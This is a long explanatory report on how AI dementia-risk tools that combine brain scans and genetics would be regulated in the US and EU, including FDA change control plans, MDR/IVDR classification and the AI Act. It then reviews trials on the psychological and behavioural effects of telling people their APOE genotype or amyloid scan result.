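### Gottlieb's proposal for academic centres

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to settle the status of AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued in 2026 for a specific set of rules that would regulate these models without holding them to the requirements for commercial devices. Three experts told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that they supported the plan.

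The proposal has a practical advantage for a tool like this one because a hospital can test a model on its own scanners and patients every year, whereas the FDA mostly reviews data collected elsewhere before launch. Requiring full device review of every local model could also discourage hospitals from building useful ones.

Other specialists want more central control. In proposals published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls for a new federal office, funded by developer fees, to certify clinical AI that acts autonomously. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) describes recommendations for a larger FDA role and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinics.

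Relying on single hospitals also works poorly for dementia forecasting, because cases accumulate slowly. If an academic centre tested 500 healthy people a year and 5% of them developed MCI or dementia within five years, each year's group would supply 25 cases. The centre would need four groups to reach 100 cases, and the last group would complete its follow-up about nine years after the programme began. Separate rules for academic centres would work for dementia forecasting only if they required the centres to pool their results.

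### How Alzheimer's blood tests obtained clearance

The blood tests show what the FDA accepts for a more established technology. Their category began in May 2022, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for a spinal fluid test from the Japanese company Fujirebio. Blood tests have since been cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The FDA did not formally publish the classification until April 2026 (FDA, 2026).

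| Test | Cleared | Main evidence | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujirebio's Lumipulse, which compares p-tau217 with amyloid | May 2025 | 499 people with cognitive impairment: 91.7% of positive results and 97.3% of negative results agreed with PET or spinal fluid | Aged 55 or over, with signs and symptoms |
| Roche's Elecsys pTau181 | October 2025 | 312 people: 97.9% of negative results were correct | Aged 55 or over, with signs or complaints of cognitive decline, in primary care |

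Fewer than a fifth of the people in Fujirebio's study had an indeterminate result, and the agreement figures exclude them. The third test, PrecivityAD2 from the American company C2N, was already available as a laboratory-developed test. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that C2N applied in September 2025 and obtained clearance on 19 August 2026, almost 11 months later. A laboratory may choose FDA review even when the law does not require it, perhaps because clearance reassures doctors and insurers.

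Neither indication in the table covers people without symptoms. The supporting studies were relatively quick because PET or spinal fluid tests could show within weeks whether a result was right. An imaging-genetics tool that estimated the probability of amyloid in memory-clinic patients could use the same design with a few hundred people.

If TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 succeeds, makers of p-tau217 blood tests will have a strong case for extending their labels to people without symptoms, because Lilly used p-tau217 to select participants. The maker of an imaging-genetics tool would not have that evidence unless a sponsor also used the tool in a trial.

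### Updating the model after authorisation

Manufacturers often want to retrain an AI model after its launch, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has agreed to in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the final guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

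1. A description of the modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, including the risk of bias.

Suppose the imaging-genetics tool was authorised for scanners from two manufacturers, and its maker wants to add a third manufacturer. A predetermined change control plan could list this change and require the company to scan 60 people on both an old and a new machine within a few weeks. For 95% of them, the two risk estimates might have to agree within two percentage points. The retrained model would also have to do as well as the old one on a sealed set of test cases. Under the plan, the company could release the model without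 a new submission only if it passed both tests. It would then tell users what had changed and watch for problems.

The company could not use the plan to extend the forecast from five years to ten. The FDA's examples allow a manufacturer to retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but adding a new predictive claim needs a new submission.

| Update | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Accept scans from another manufacturer's scanner | Yes, if the plan lists it and the model passes the tests |
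| Correct the estimates for an ancestry group whose risk the tool overstates | Probably, because the FDA allows improvements for a defined group |
| Add p-tau217 as an input | Probably not, since the FDA excludes adding thermal images to a tool that reads photographs of skin |
| Forecast ten years ahead | No, because it is a new predictive claim |
| Send results straight to patients | No, because it changes who uses the tool |

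A manufacturer that departs from its predetermined change control plan can break the law, because the FDA may treat the device as adulterated or misbranded. The Bipartisan Policy Center finds these plans too restrictive because they give companies limited room to update models or expand indications without new submissions.

A company can check a monitor's false alarms within days, but it would have to check a new version of a five-year dementia forecast on stored scans from people whose outcomes are already known. Reusing the same cases for each update would make them a less independent test, so an outside group should hold the cases and add new ones as more participants complete their follow-up.

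### Guidance the FDA has not finished

In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering development, marketing submissions and monitoring after launch. The draft recommends how manufacturers should address bias and transparency, and when a submission should describe the plan for monitoring performance (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

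In the draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers not to use the word "validation" for training and tuning. AI developers often use it for tuning a model, whereas the FDA uses it for confirming that a finished product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A submission that reported a tuning score as "validation accuracy" could therefore mislead a reviewer.

The draft has not been finalised. It was on the second-tier list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a company planning a study now would be sensible to follow the draft, because FDA reviewers will probably take a similar approach.

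The rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Draft guidance is another priority for fiscal 2027. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

These rules could affect imaging-genetics tools that use a large language model, such as R-GenIMA. R-GenIMA returns one of four fixed labels, so the FDA might not treat it as generative. A tool that wrote a paragraph explaining a patient's risk would probably count as generative. Its wording could vary each time a doctor ran the same scan, or it could cite hippocampal shrinkage when the estimate depended on age. A manufacturer can test for varying wording by running each patient's data many times, but a wrong explanation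 is harder to detect. Until the FDA publishes its draft, the safer design is to calculate the risk with a fixed model and report it in a standard template.

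## Obtaining a CE mark in the European Union

In the EU, a manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own medical device to declare that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must first check the evidence and issue a certificate. No central agency authorises devices as the FDA does in the US, so the maker of the imaging-genetics tool for healthy people would deal mainly with a notified body.

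A manufacturer would first have to work out which of two laws applies. The medical devices regulation (MDR) covers scanners and the software that reads scans. The in vitro diagnostics regulation (IVDR) covers tests of samples taken from the body, including genetic tests and the software that interprets them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts 51 notified bodies for the MDR and only 19 for the IVDR, so which law applies may also affect how long the manufacturer waits.

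### Which regulation governs a scan combined with a genetic test

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states' device authorities, explains how to choose in its guidance on qualifying and classifying software, which it revised in June 2025. The manufacturer works through three questions:

1. Does the software provide the kind of information an in vitro test provides, such as whether someone has a disease or a predisposition to one? If not, the MDR applies.
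2. Does all its data come from in vitro tests? If so, the IVDR applies.
3. If the data are mixed, do the in vitro tests substantially drive the intended purpose? If so, the IVDR applies, and otherwise the MDR does.

A dementia forecast is information about predisposition, and the tool uses mixed data, so the applicable regulation depends on the last question. The group does not set a threshold for "substantially", but a manufacturer could measure how much worse the model performs without each input. If R-GenIMA's high accuracy from genes alone were sound, its predictions would depend mostly on genetic data and the IVDR would apply. In the Swedish memory clinics, APOE and MRI added equally little, so those results do not clearly favor either regulation.

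Which regulation applies may also depend on age. APOE e4 multiplies the five-year risk most in people in their early sixties, when most scans look normal, so the forecast for this group would depend mainly on genes. For people in their eighties, the scan would probably matter more. A manufacturer should therefore define the age range in its intended use before choosing a regulation, and agree the choice with its notified body before starting a long study.

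### One combined product or two linked ones

The manufacturer could also try to avoid the question by splitting the tool in two.

| | One combined product | Two linked products |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor receives | One risk estimate | A scan result and a genetic result |
| Regulation | MDR or IVDR, depending on which data drive the estimate | MDR for the scan software, IVDR for the genetic test |
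| Certificates | One | Two |
| Evidence | The whole model's performance | Each part's performance |
| Updates | A significant change to either half affects the whole product | The company can change one part without recertifying the other |

Splitting the software into an imaging program and a genetics program works only if the doctor weighs the two results. If either program merges them into one estimate, it uses mixed data and raises the same regulatory question again. Splitting also removes the proposed advantage of an imaging-genetics model, which is that it learns how to weigh a genetic variant and a brain region together.

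A more practical plan is to certify only the software that combines the data and to rely on a laboratory's CE-marked genotyping kit. The manufacturer would then have to check that the kit's intended purpose covers the variants the software uses, which would be much easier if the software used only APOE.

### Which risk class applies

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if doctors use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or surgery, and to III if it could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 classifies software that monitors the body's processes separately, and all other software is class I.

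The Coordination Group's guidance applies the rule through a table adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The table combines how serious the patient's situation is with how directly the software affects care.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or decides treatment | Software drives the next steps in care | Software only informs care |
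|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Dementia is serious, and a doctor would weigh a five-year forecast alongside other information, so class IIa is the most likely classification for a tool used to disclose risk. A notified body could argue for class IIb if the tool is used for memory-clinic triage and a low score would end the investigation. The manufacturer could weaken that argument by stating on the label that a low score must not be used to cancel further tests. Its marketing would have to be consistent with that statement, since a brochure offering to spare patients further tests would give the notified body reason to doubt the label.

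The IVDR has four classes, A to D, with D the highest risk. Rule 3 puts human genetic testing in class C regardless of how much harm a wrong result could do, so a tool's class is much easier to predict if the IVDR governs it. The IVDR also requires clinics to give people who have genetic tests relevant information and, in some cases, access to counselling.

### What the notified body checks

The class determines how closely a notified body looks and how much the manufacturer must report later.

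| Current requirement | MDR class IIa | MDR class IIb software | IVDR class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical files reviewed | One product from each broad category | One from each narrower group | One from each narrower group |
| Safety update report | At least every two years | Every year | Every year |
| Public summary of safety and performance | No | No | Yes |

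Sampling makes little difference to a company with one product, because that product's file will be the one sampled. The public summary matters more to buyers, because a hospital could read the evidence summary for a class C tool but would have to ask the manufacturer for one for a class IIa or IIb tool.

The evidence itself has a similar structure under both regulations. For the imaging-genetics tool, the manufacturer would have to show three things:

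- Scientific validity: the inputs are associated with dementia. Published studies of APOE e4 and hippocampal shrinkage already show this, but the manufacturer would need separate support for any less familiar variants or brain regions that the model uses.
- Analytical performance: the tool measures correctly and repeatably. The genotype agrees with DNA sequencing, and two scans of the same person on different machines give nearly the same estimate.
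- Clinical performance: the estimate is right in the people the tool is for. This takes the long validation study, with calibration in each ancestry group.

Under the IVDR, the benefit of a test is accurate medical information, since what happens to the patient afterwards depends on other care. The MDR defines clinical benefit as a measurable effect on outcomes that matter to patients, including outcomes related to diagnosis. A manufacturer could probably satisfy either regulation without a trial showing that people who received a forecast were better off. As with FDA review, buyers would have to look for evidence of clinical utility themselves.

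The study design can add another approval step. If researchers disclose the risk estimates to participants or their doctors, the results could change someone's care, and the IVDR then requires authorisation from the national authority. A trial that randomly assigned people to receive their estimate or not would need this authorisation. A performance study that withholds the estimates carries little extra risk.

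### Dementia software that already has a CE mark

Companies already sell memory clinics CE-marked software, such as cNeuro (Combinostics, Finland) and icobrain (icometrix, Belgium), that measures brain regions on an MRI scan and compares them with reference values. A claim to measure shrinkage is much more modest than a claim to forecast dementia. Under the MDR, software of this type usually falls in class IIa or IIb.

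The published evidence for cNeuro, which has a CE mark, includes the Amsterdam brain-age study by De Vries's team. That study covered memory-clinic patients and did not produce a calibrated five-year risk for healthy people, so despite the CE mark, it could not support an intended use of predicting that risk. As of December 2026, no CE-marked software appears to combine scans with genetic data to forecast dementia in people without symptoms.

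A CE mark can also be weaker evidence than a buyer expects. Under the older EU directive, many software makers placed their products in class I and certified them without a notified body. Some of these products can stay on sale during the MDR's transitional period if the manufacturer has applied for a new certificate and has not significantly changed the design or purpose. The period ends on 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on the product's class. An independent organisation may not yet have finished reviewing the evidence for such a product.

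A buyer can resolve this by asking for the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, which together show the regulation, the class, the notified body and the intended purpose. Buyers can also check EUDAMED, the EU's device database, where manufacturers have had to register devices since 28 May 2026 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

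### Tools that a hospital makes for itself

A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients may not need a CE mark at all. Article 5(5) of each regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The exemption covers software as well as laboratory tests, so an EU hospital has a clearer legal position than an American one that combines its own genetic test with its own image analysis. The main conditions are:

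- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a suitable quality management system, and for in vitro tests the laboratory also meets the standard EN ISO 15189 or national rules.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the right level of performance.
- It meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements and documents how.
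- It publishes a declaration with details of the device, and gives the authorities information when they ask.
- It reviews its experience with the device and corrects any problems.

The condition about equivalent products already applies under the MDR but will apply under the IVDR only from 31 December 2030. A hospital could easily meet it now for an imaging-genetics tool, because no such product seems to be on sale. If a company later obtained a CE mark for one, the hospital would have to explain why it still needed its own version.

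No notified body checks the hospital's evidence before the first patient receives a result. Article 5(5) legally requires the hospital to show that the device performs properly, but an authority might not look at the documentation for years.

The ban on transfer is a particular problem for dementia forecasting because a single hospital sees too few new cases to test a forecast quickly on its own. Hospitals can share results, but under the current rules they cannot share one frozen model and test it together as an in-house device.

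### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to the device regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device is "high-risk" if the device regulations require a notified body to assess it. The imaging-genetics tool would be high-risk in class IIa or above under the MDR, or in class C under the IVDR. A hospital's in-house tool would probably not be, because no notified body is involved.

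The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, delayed the start of the high-risk rules for devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The table shows what the main duties would mean for this tool and how far the device regulations already cover them.

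| AI Act duty | What the manufacturer of this tool would do | Overlap with the MDR and IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Show that the training data suit the intended patients, and look for bias by ancestry, sex and education | Partial: the device rules focus on evidence for the finished product |
| Logging | Make the software automatically record each use | Little |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that a doctor can understand its limits, notice errors and overrule it | Partial: the device rules cover usability and training |
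| Transparency | State the tool's accuracy, its limits and its performance in particular groups | Large: the instructions for use already contain much of this |
| Risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity | Extend the existing files to cover risks specific to AI | Large |

The AI Act would change data governance the most for these tools, because developers have mostly relied on ADNI, whose volunteers are unrepresentative. A notified body that applied only the device rules would focus on how the finished tool performed in its validation study. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would also have to justify training the tool on ADNI data and explain what it did about the people missing from that data.

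Correcting bias by ancestry requires data on ancestry, which EU privacy law protects as sensitive. The amended Act lets developers process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, according to Cuatrecasas. Deletion could make it difficult to check whether the next version of the model has the same fault. In the long term, it would be better for an outside group to lawfully hold its own test data with ancestry recorded.

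Manufacturers and hospitals must keep an AI tool's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. A five-year forecast cannot be checked after six months, so a manufacturer that kept logs only for the minimum period would have no forecasts to compare with the outcomes. It should keep a record of each estimate, the model version and the quality of the inputs until the forecast period ends.

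The term "validation data" can also cause confusion, because the AI Act uses it for data that developers use to tune a model, a usage the FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to avoid. A manufacturer that keeps one technical file for both laws should define "validation" at the start.

The notified body checks the AI Act requirements as part of the normal device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a second certificate and can put everything in one technical file. The law firm Taylor Wessing recommends building the new duties into the existing quality system and documentation. It also says that negotiators on the Omnibus agreed to let the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that repeat equivalent device rules. Until the Commission does so, manufacturers have to satisfy both.

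The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that, under another amendment, AI that only assists users or improves performance will no longer automatically be high-risk, provided its failure could not endanger anyone. This might exempt a feature that sorts incoming scans, but it will probably not exempt dementia forecasting software, which is itself the medical device.

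### Products launched before August 2028

A manufacturer that launches before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A memory-clinic triage tool could plausibly launch in time, but a tool that forecasts five-year risk would miss the date if its validation study started in 2027.

This exemption gives companies a reason not to improve their models. Suppose a company launches a triage tool in early 2028 and finds in 2029 that it overestimates risk in people of African ancestry. Retraining the model might count as a significant design change and make the tool subject to all the high-risk duties, while leaving the error in place would not. The device rules still require the company to act on a safety problem, but it might add a warning to the instructions instead of improving the model.

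### The Commission's proposal to change the device rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a broader reform of both device regulations. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* and Trevino describe changes that would affect a dementia tool.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software under MDR Rule 11 | Usually class IIa or higher | Class I, unless one of the listed situations puts it higher |
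| AI Act's high-risk rules | Apply directly from August 2028 | Mostly no longer apply directly, though the Commission could write similar rules into device law |
| Certificates | Last up to five years | Do not expire, but notified bodies carry out periodic reviews |
| Safety update reports for classes IIb and C | Every year | Every two years |
| Public summary for class C tests | Required | Required only for self-tests and companion diagnostics, which doctors use to choose a drug |
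| In-house devices | Hospitals may not transfer them | Hospitals could transfer them if this served public health |
| Performance studies that need only routine blood samples | Some need authorisation | No authorisation |

Software that moved from class IIa to class I under the new Rule 11 could avoid both independent review and the AI Act's high-risk requirements, whether or not the rest of the reform passed. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, and a device that doesn't need a notified body is not high-risk under the AI Act.

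A dementia forecast would probably stay in class IIa because the condition is serious, but the wording is uncertain. Gleiss Lutz warns that its broad terms could put software in class IIa even in non-serious situations, which would defeat the purpose. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to keep software with little effect on patients out of the high classes. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said that it was complicated to turn the regulators' table into legal wording and invited suggestions.

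Rule 11 is part of the MDR, so the change would not benefit tools governed by the IVDR. Manufacturers would therefore have a stronger reason to argue that the scan, rather than the genetic test, drives their tool's forecast. Without a clearer measure of "substantially driven" from the Coordination Group, similar tools could end up in very different classes.

Two other changes could help developers of dementia tools. Allowing hospitals to transfer in-house software would make it easier for them to test one model together and pool their cases. According to Alkhayat, the Commission also wants notified bodies to be able to agree software changes in advance, as the FDA does with its change control plans.

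The makers of most class C genetic tools would no longer have to publish a summary of their evidence, so buyers would lose some information. Trevino argues more generally that the changes for in vitro tests remove outside checks but leave the underlying duties in place. A weak study protocol that an authority would have caught early might go unnoticed until a notified body reviews the finished product, or until after patients have used it.

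### Where the proposal stands in Parliament and Council

During the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, Parliament voted on 26 March 2026 to move both device regulations to the part of the AI Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly, as Medical Device Network reports. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted devices to remain subject to both sets of rules. The Council's view prevailed in the deal of 7 May, which moved only machinery.

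COM(2025) 1023 reopened the question of how the AI Act should apply to medical devices, and governments have since softened their position. In June, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that several delegations supported limiting the Act's application to these devices, though some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law. On 8 December, the health ministers agreed a common position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*.

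Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely retaining the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament expects to vote around the new year or early in 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, so the August 2028 date and the current classes remain law for now.

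### The argument over two sets of rules

Manufacturers want a single set of rules. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device makers' association MedTech Europe, argues that the device regulations are already rigorous and that adding the AI Act's duties brings paperwork and delay without making products safer. The association says it does not want to drop the safeguards. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* praises Parliament's March position for keeping human oversight, data governance and logging while leaving the checks to the notified bodies that already assess devices. *MDR-Reform*, from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, welcomes the health committee's text for similar reasons, including its treatment of the AI Act.

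The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection organisations, opposes the exemptions. On the day of the committee vote, it warned that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* makes the same criticism of the governments' position and objects to weaker safety requirements for AI. It suggests lighter checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. Some TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn money from these checks, while MedTech Europe's members would save money without them.

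For an imaging-genetics tool, industry is largely right that requirements for risk management, documentation and instructions for use are duplicated. Its argument is weaker for training data and logging, which the device regulations hardly address. Unrepresentative training data and possible data leakage were among the main weaknesses of earlier models.

The outcome therefore depends on whether and when the Commission writes equivalent rules into device law. Under the proposal, it would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account whenever it adopted detailed rules for devices. Trevino points out that until those rules exist, the boundary will be open to interpretation. If the AI Act stopped applying to devices before the new rules were ready, a manufacturer could obtain a certificate without documenting its training data in the detail the Act requires.

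A company developing a tool now should keep those records anyway. It can add a risk file or rewrite its instructions shortly before applying for a certificate, but years later it may not be able to work out which people, scans and genotyping chips went into the training data.

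## What happens when people learn their genetic risk

A manufacturer can probably get a dementia risk tool authorised in the United States or the EU without proving that people benefit from knowing their result. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from studies in which researchers told healthy people their APOE genotype, or whether a scan had found amyloid in their brain, and then checked how they coped. Most measured mood and distress. Fewer looked at what people did with the information, and very few tested whether it affected their memory.

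### The first REVEAL trial

In the 1990s expert groups advised against APOE testing for healthy people, partly because they feared its emotional effects. The Risk Evaluation and Education for Alzheimer's Disease (REVEAL) study tested for these effects in a randomised trial. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) describes 162 adults without symptoms who had a parent with Alzheimer's. Genetic counsellors told 111 of them their genotype and the associated risk. The other 51 received a risk estimate based only on age, sex and family history. The trial therefore shows the effect of adding a genotype to a family-based estimate, but not how either compares with receiving no estimate.

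| Average score one year later | Not told | Told they have e4 | Told they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 63) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Depression (0 to 60) | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Distress about the test (0 to 75) | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

Anxiety and depression hardly differed between the groups at any point in the year. The results ruled out a difference of five points, which the team had decided would matter to a person.

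Distress about the test did vary with the result. The team measured it with the Impact of Event Scale, on which people rate, for example, how often they think about an event when they don't mean to. A score of 20 or more may indicate significant distress. Six weeks after the result, people with e4 averaged 9.4, compared with 6.7 for those who had not learned their genotype, and the trial could not rule out a five-point difference. People without e4 had less distress than carriers for most of the year. Carriers more often described the overall effect of learning their genotype as negative, but they were as likely as non-carriers to say they would take the test again.

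Averages can hide a few bad reactions, so staff interviewed anyone whose anxiety or depression score rose past a set limit. Scores rose that far in 3 of the 51 people not told their result, 4 of the 58 told they did not have e4 and 6 of the 53 told they did. All of them blamed something other than the test, such as illness in the family or stress at work. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If one carrier in 50 had a severe reaction, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 53 carriers did.

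The participants were also an unusual group. They averaged 53 years of age and nearly 17 years of education, and 94% were White. Of the 301 people who had a first telephone interview, 183 later gave blood. The team excluded people with high anxiety or depression scores before the trial began. Those who remained were keen to know their genotype, and 16% of those who did not learn it withdrew, compared with 5% of those who did.

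### Shorter and remote counselling

Later REVEAL trials tested cheaper ways of giving people their results. In the second, a brochure worked as well as a long education session, as long as people still received their result from a trained professional. In the third, telephone disclosure worked as well as face-to-face disclosure for people without e4, but the trial had too few carriers to show whether the same was true for them. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information*, an analysis of both trials, reports that they excluded anyone with two or more affected parents or siblings, so people with the strongest family histories are missing.

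Roberts (2013), a REVEAL investigator, counted 699 relatives of people with Alzheimer's across the trials. He reported that 59% of participants rated the impact of the risk information as positive, 27% neutral and 14% negative. The REVEAL trials long dominated the field. A 2016 review, *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, included 14 studies, all American, and 11 used REVEAL data.

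The largest trial of remote disclosure, *CONNECT4 APOE* (Wood, Langbaum and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned cognitively unimpaired people aged 60 to 75 to learn their genotype by telephone or by video, and 598 received it. All were candidates for a drug trial that accepted only people with e4, so most (437) were carriers, including 130 with two copies. Over six months, the two methods gave similar results for knowledge, distress and depression. About one video call in five had technical problems, and 18 people had to switch to the telephone. The trial had no comparison group that did not learn their genotype, so it cannot show that either method is harmless.

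CONNECT4 also recorded how likely people thought they were to develop Alzheimer's. Before getting their results, people without e4 put their chance at about 44% on average. Within a week, they had lowered it by about 21 points, but six months later it was only 13 points below where it started. People with two copies of e4 began at about 50% and hardly changed their estimate. Many participants had therefore overestimated their risk before testing.

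*Tele-Genetic Versus Onsite Counseling for APOE Disclosure* (Makri, Angelidou and colleagues, 2025) compared video with face-to-face sessions in 93 Greek relatives of people with Alzheimer's. Unusually, 50 of them had MCI. Anxiety and depression did not rise over six months with either format, and people with MCI were no more distressed than the others. But after six months only 58% of people with MCI could correctly recall their genotype, compared with 98% of the healthy relatives. Clinics therefore can't assume that someone with MCI will remember a risk estimate.

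### Learning an amyloid result

The A4 trial of solanezumab required volunteers to learn the result of their amyloid scan. *Short-term Psychological Outcomes of Disclosing Amyloid Imaging Results to Research Participants* (2020) compared 1,167 people with elevated amyloid with 538 people without it. Changes in depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts were almost identical in the two groups. People with elevated amyloid became slightly more concerned about Alzheimer's disease, and the others slightly less. Staff had prepared everyone for the result, and 94.5% of participants were White.

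NIA's *Sharing concerning test results with Alzheimer's research participants does not cause distress* reports on interviews with 80 of these volunteers. Those with elevated amyloid took the result more seriously than other medical tests, and some feared others would treat them differently. Two thirds of those without elevated amyloid felt relieved, and about half now put their memory lapses down to normal ageing. That belief could be harmful if it led someone to ignore a real decline later.

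The most useful study for judging a combined tool comes from AHEAD 3-45, the lecanemab prevention trial, because its staff gave people an amyloid result and an APOE genotype at the same visit. *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,414 cognitively unimpaired people aged 55 to 80. Staff telephoned them one to three days after the visit and used the same distress scale as REVEAL.

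| Amyloid on the scan | No e4 copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Intermediate | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Elevated | 8.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 |

Both results independently raised distress, but every average score stayed below 20. Women, younger people, people with a family history and people already worried about their memory were more distressed. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4 in the group with two copies and elevated amyloid. If the scores followed a typical skewed curve, about a quarter of that group would have scored 20 or more.

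People's concern about developing dementia rose when a scan showed elevated amyloid and fell when it found none. Their genotype made no significant difference once the scan result was taken into account. Grill and colleagues suggest that people gave the scan priority when they thought about their future.

In ordinary memory clinics, reactions look similar but somewhat stronger. Caprioglio and colleagues, in *Analysis of Psychological Symptoms Following Disclosure of Amyloid–Positron Emission Tomography Imaging Results*, studied European patients with subjective cognitive decline. On a revised distress scale that runs from 0 to 88, the median score was 10 for those with amyloid and 0 for those without it. Changes in anxiety and depression did not differ significantly between the groups, and still did not in the 46 people who answered again after 13 months. *Emotional distress following amyloid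 PET result disclosure*, a study from Pittsburgh, found more distress in people who already had cognitive symptoms. Patients also want to know what they can do. In *Amyloid-PET disclosure in Subjective Cognitive Decline*, 45% of people with amyloid wanted more information six months after disclosure, for example about drug research, compared with 12% of people without it.

### Health behaviour

Supporters of testing hope that a high-risk result will lead people to exercise more and eat better. In the first REVEAL trial, people with e4 were more likely than people without it to say a year later that they had made a change to prevent Alzheimer's, with about 2.7 times the odds (Chao, Roberts and colleagues, 2008, *Health Behavior Changes After Genetic Risk Assessment for Alzheimer Disease*). In the Greek trial, every carrier reported a change after three months, compared with 49% of non-carriers.

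A figure of 100% is hard to accept at face value. The counsellors had given everyone a leaflet on healthy habits, then asked whether the test result had led them to change their lifestyle, so carriers may have given the answer they thought the counsellors wanted. All this evidence is self-reported.

HealthDay's *No negative psychological impact seen for disclosing a status*, however, describes a study of 199 cognitively normal adults whose motivation to change their lifestyle fell after they received an amyloid result, whether or not their amyloid was elevated. The researchers warned against false reassurance. *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* followed up 100 people six to nine years after a scan. Some no longer remembered their result correctly, and few described lasting distress or changes in behaviour.

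Uhlmann and colleagues cite lifestyle changes and future planning among their reasons for offering APOE tests to people who have an affected parent or sibling, or a family member known to carry e4. The evidence suggests that some people act on the result, at least for a while, but it does not show that they become healthier.

### Insurance

Long-term care insurance pays for help at home or a place in a nursing home, so people who expect to develop dementia have more reason to buy it than any other policy. Zick and colleagues (2005) examined the insurance decisions of 148 people in the first REVEAL trial. People who learned that they had e4 were nearly six times as likely to have changed their long-term care cover as people who did not learn their genotype. The groups did not differ in health, life or disability insurance.

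The ratio is imprecise because the trial was small and few people changed their insurance cover. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and taking out a new policy is a more concrete step than resolving to exercise. If a risk tool came into wide use, insurers would have a financial reason to ask for its results.

### Memory performance

Lineweaver and colleagues (2014) raised a different concern, that knowing one's genotype might itself lower a memory score. They tested 144 cognitively normal people aged 52 to 89. Of the 50 e4 carriers, half knew their genotype before the tests. Those carriers rated their memory more harshly and did worse on a verbal recall test than the carriers who did not know. Non-carriers who knew their genotype rated their memory more favourably than those who did not, but scored no better.

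These people were not randomly assigned to learn their genotype, so the carriers who knew it may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Some may have sought the result because they had already noticed a decline.

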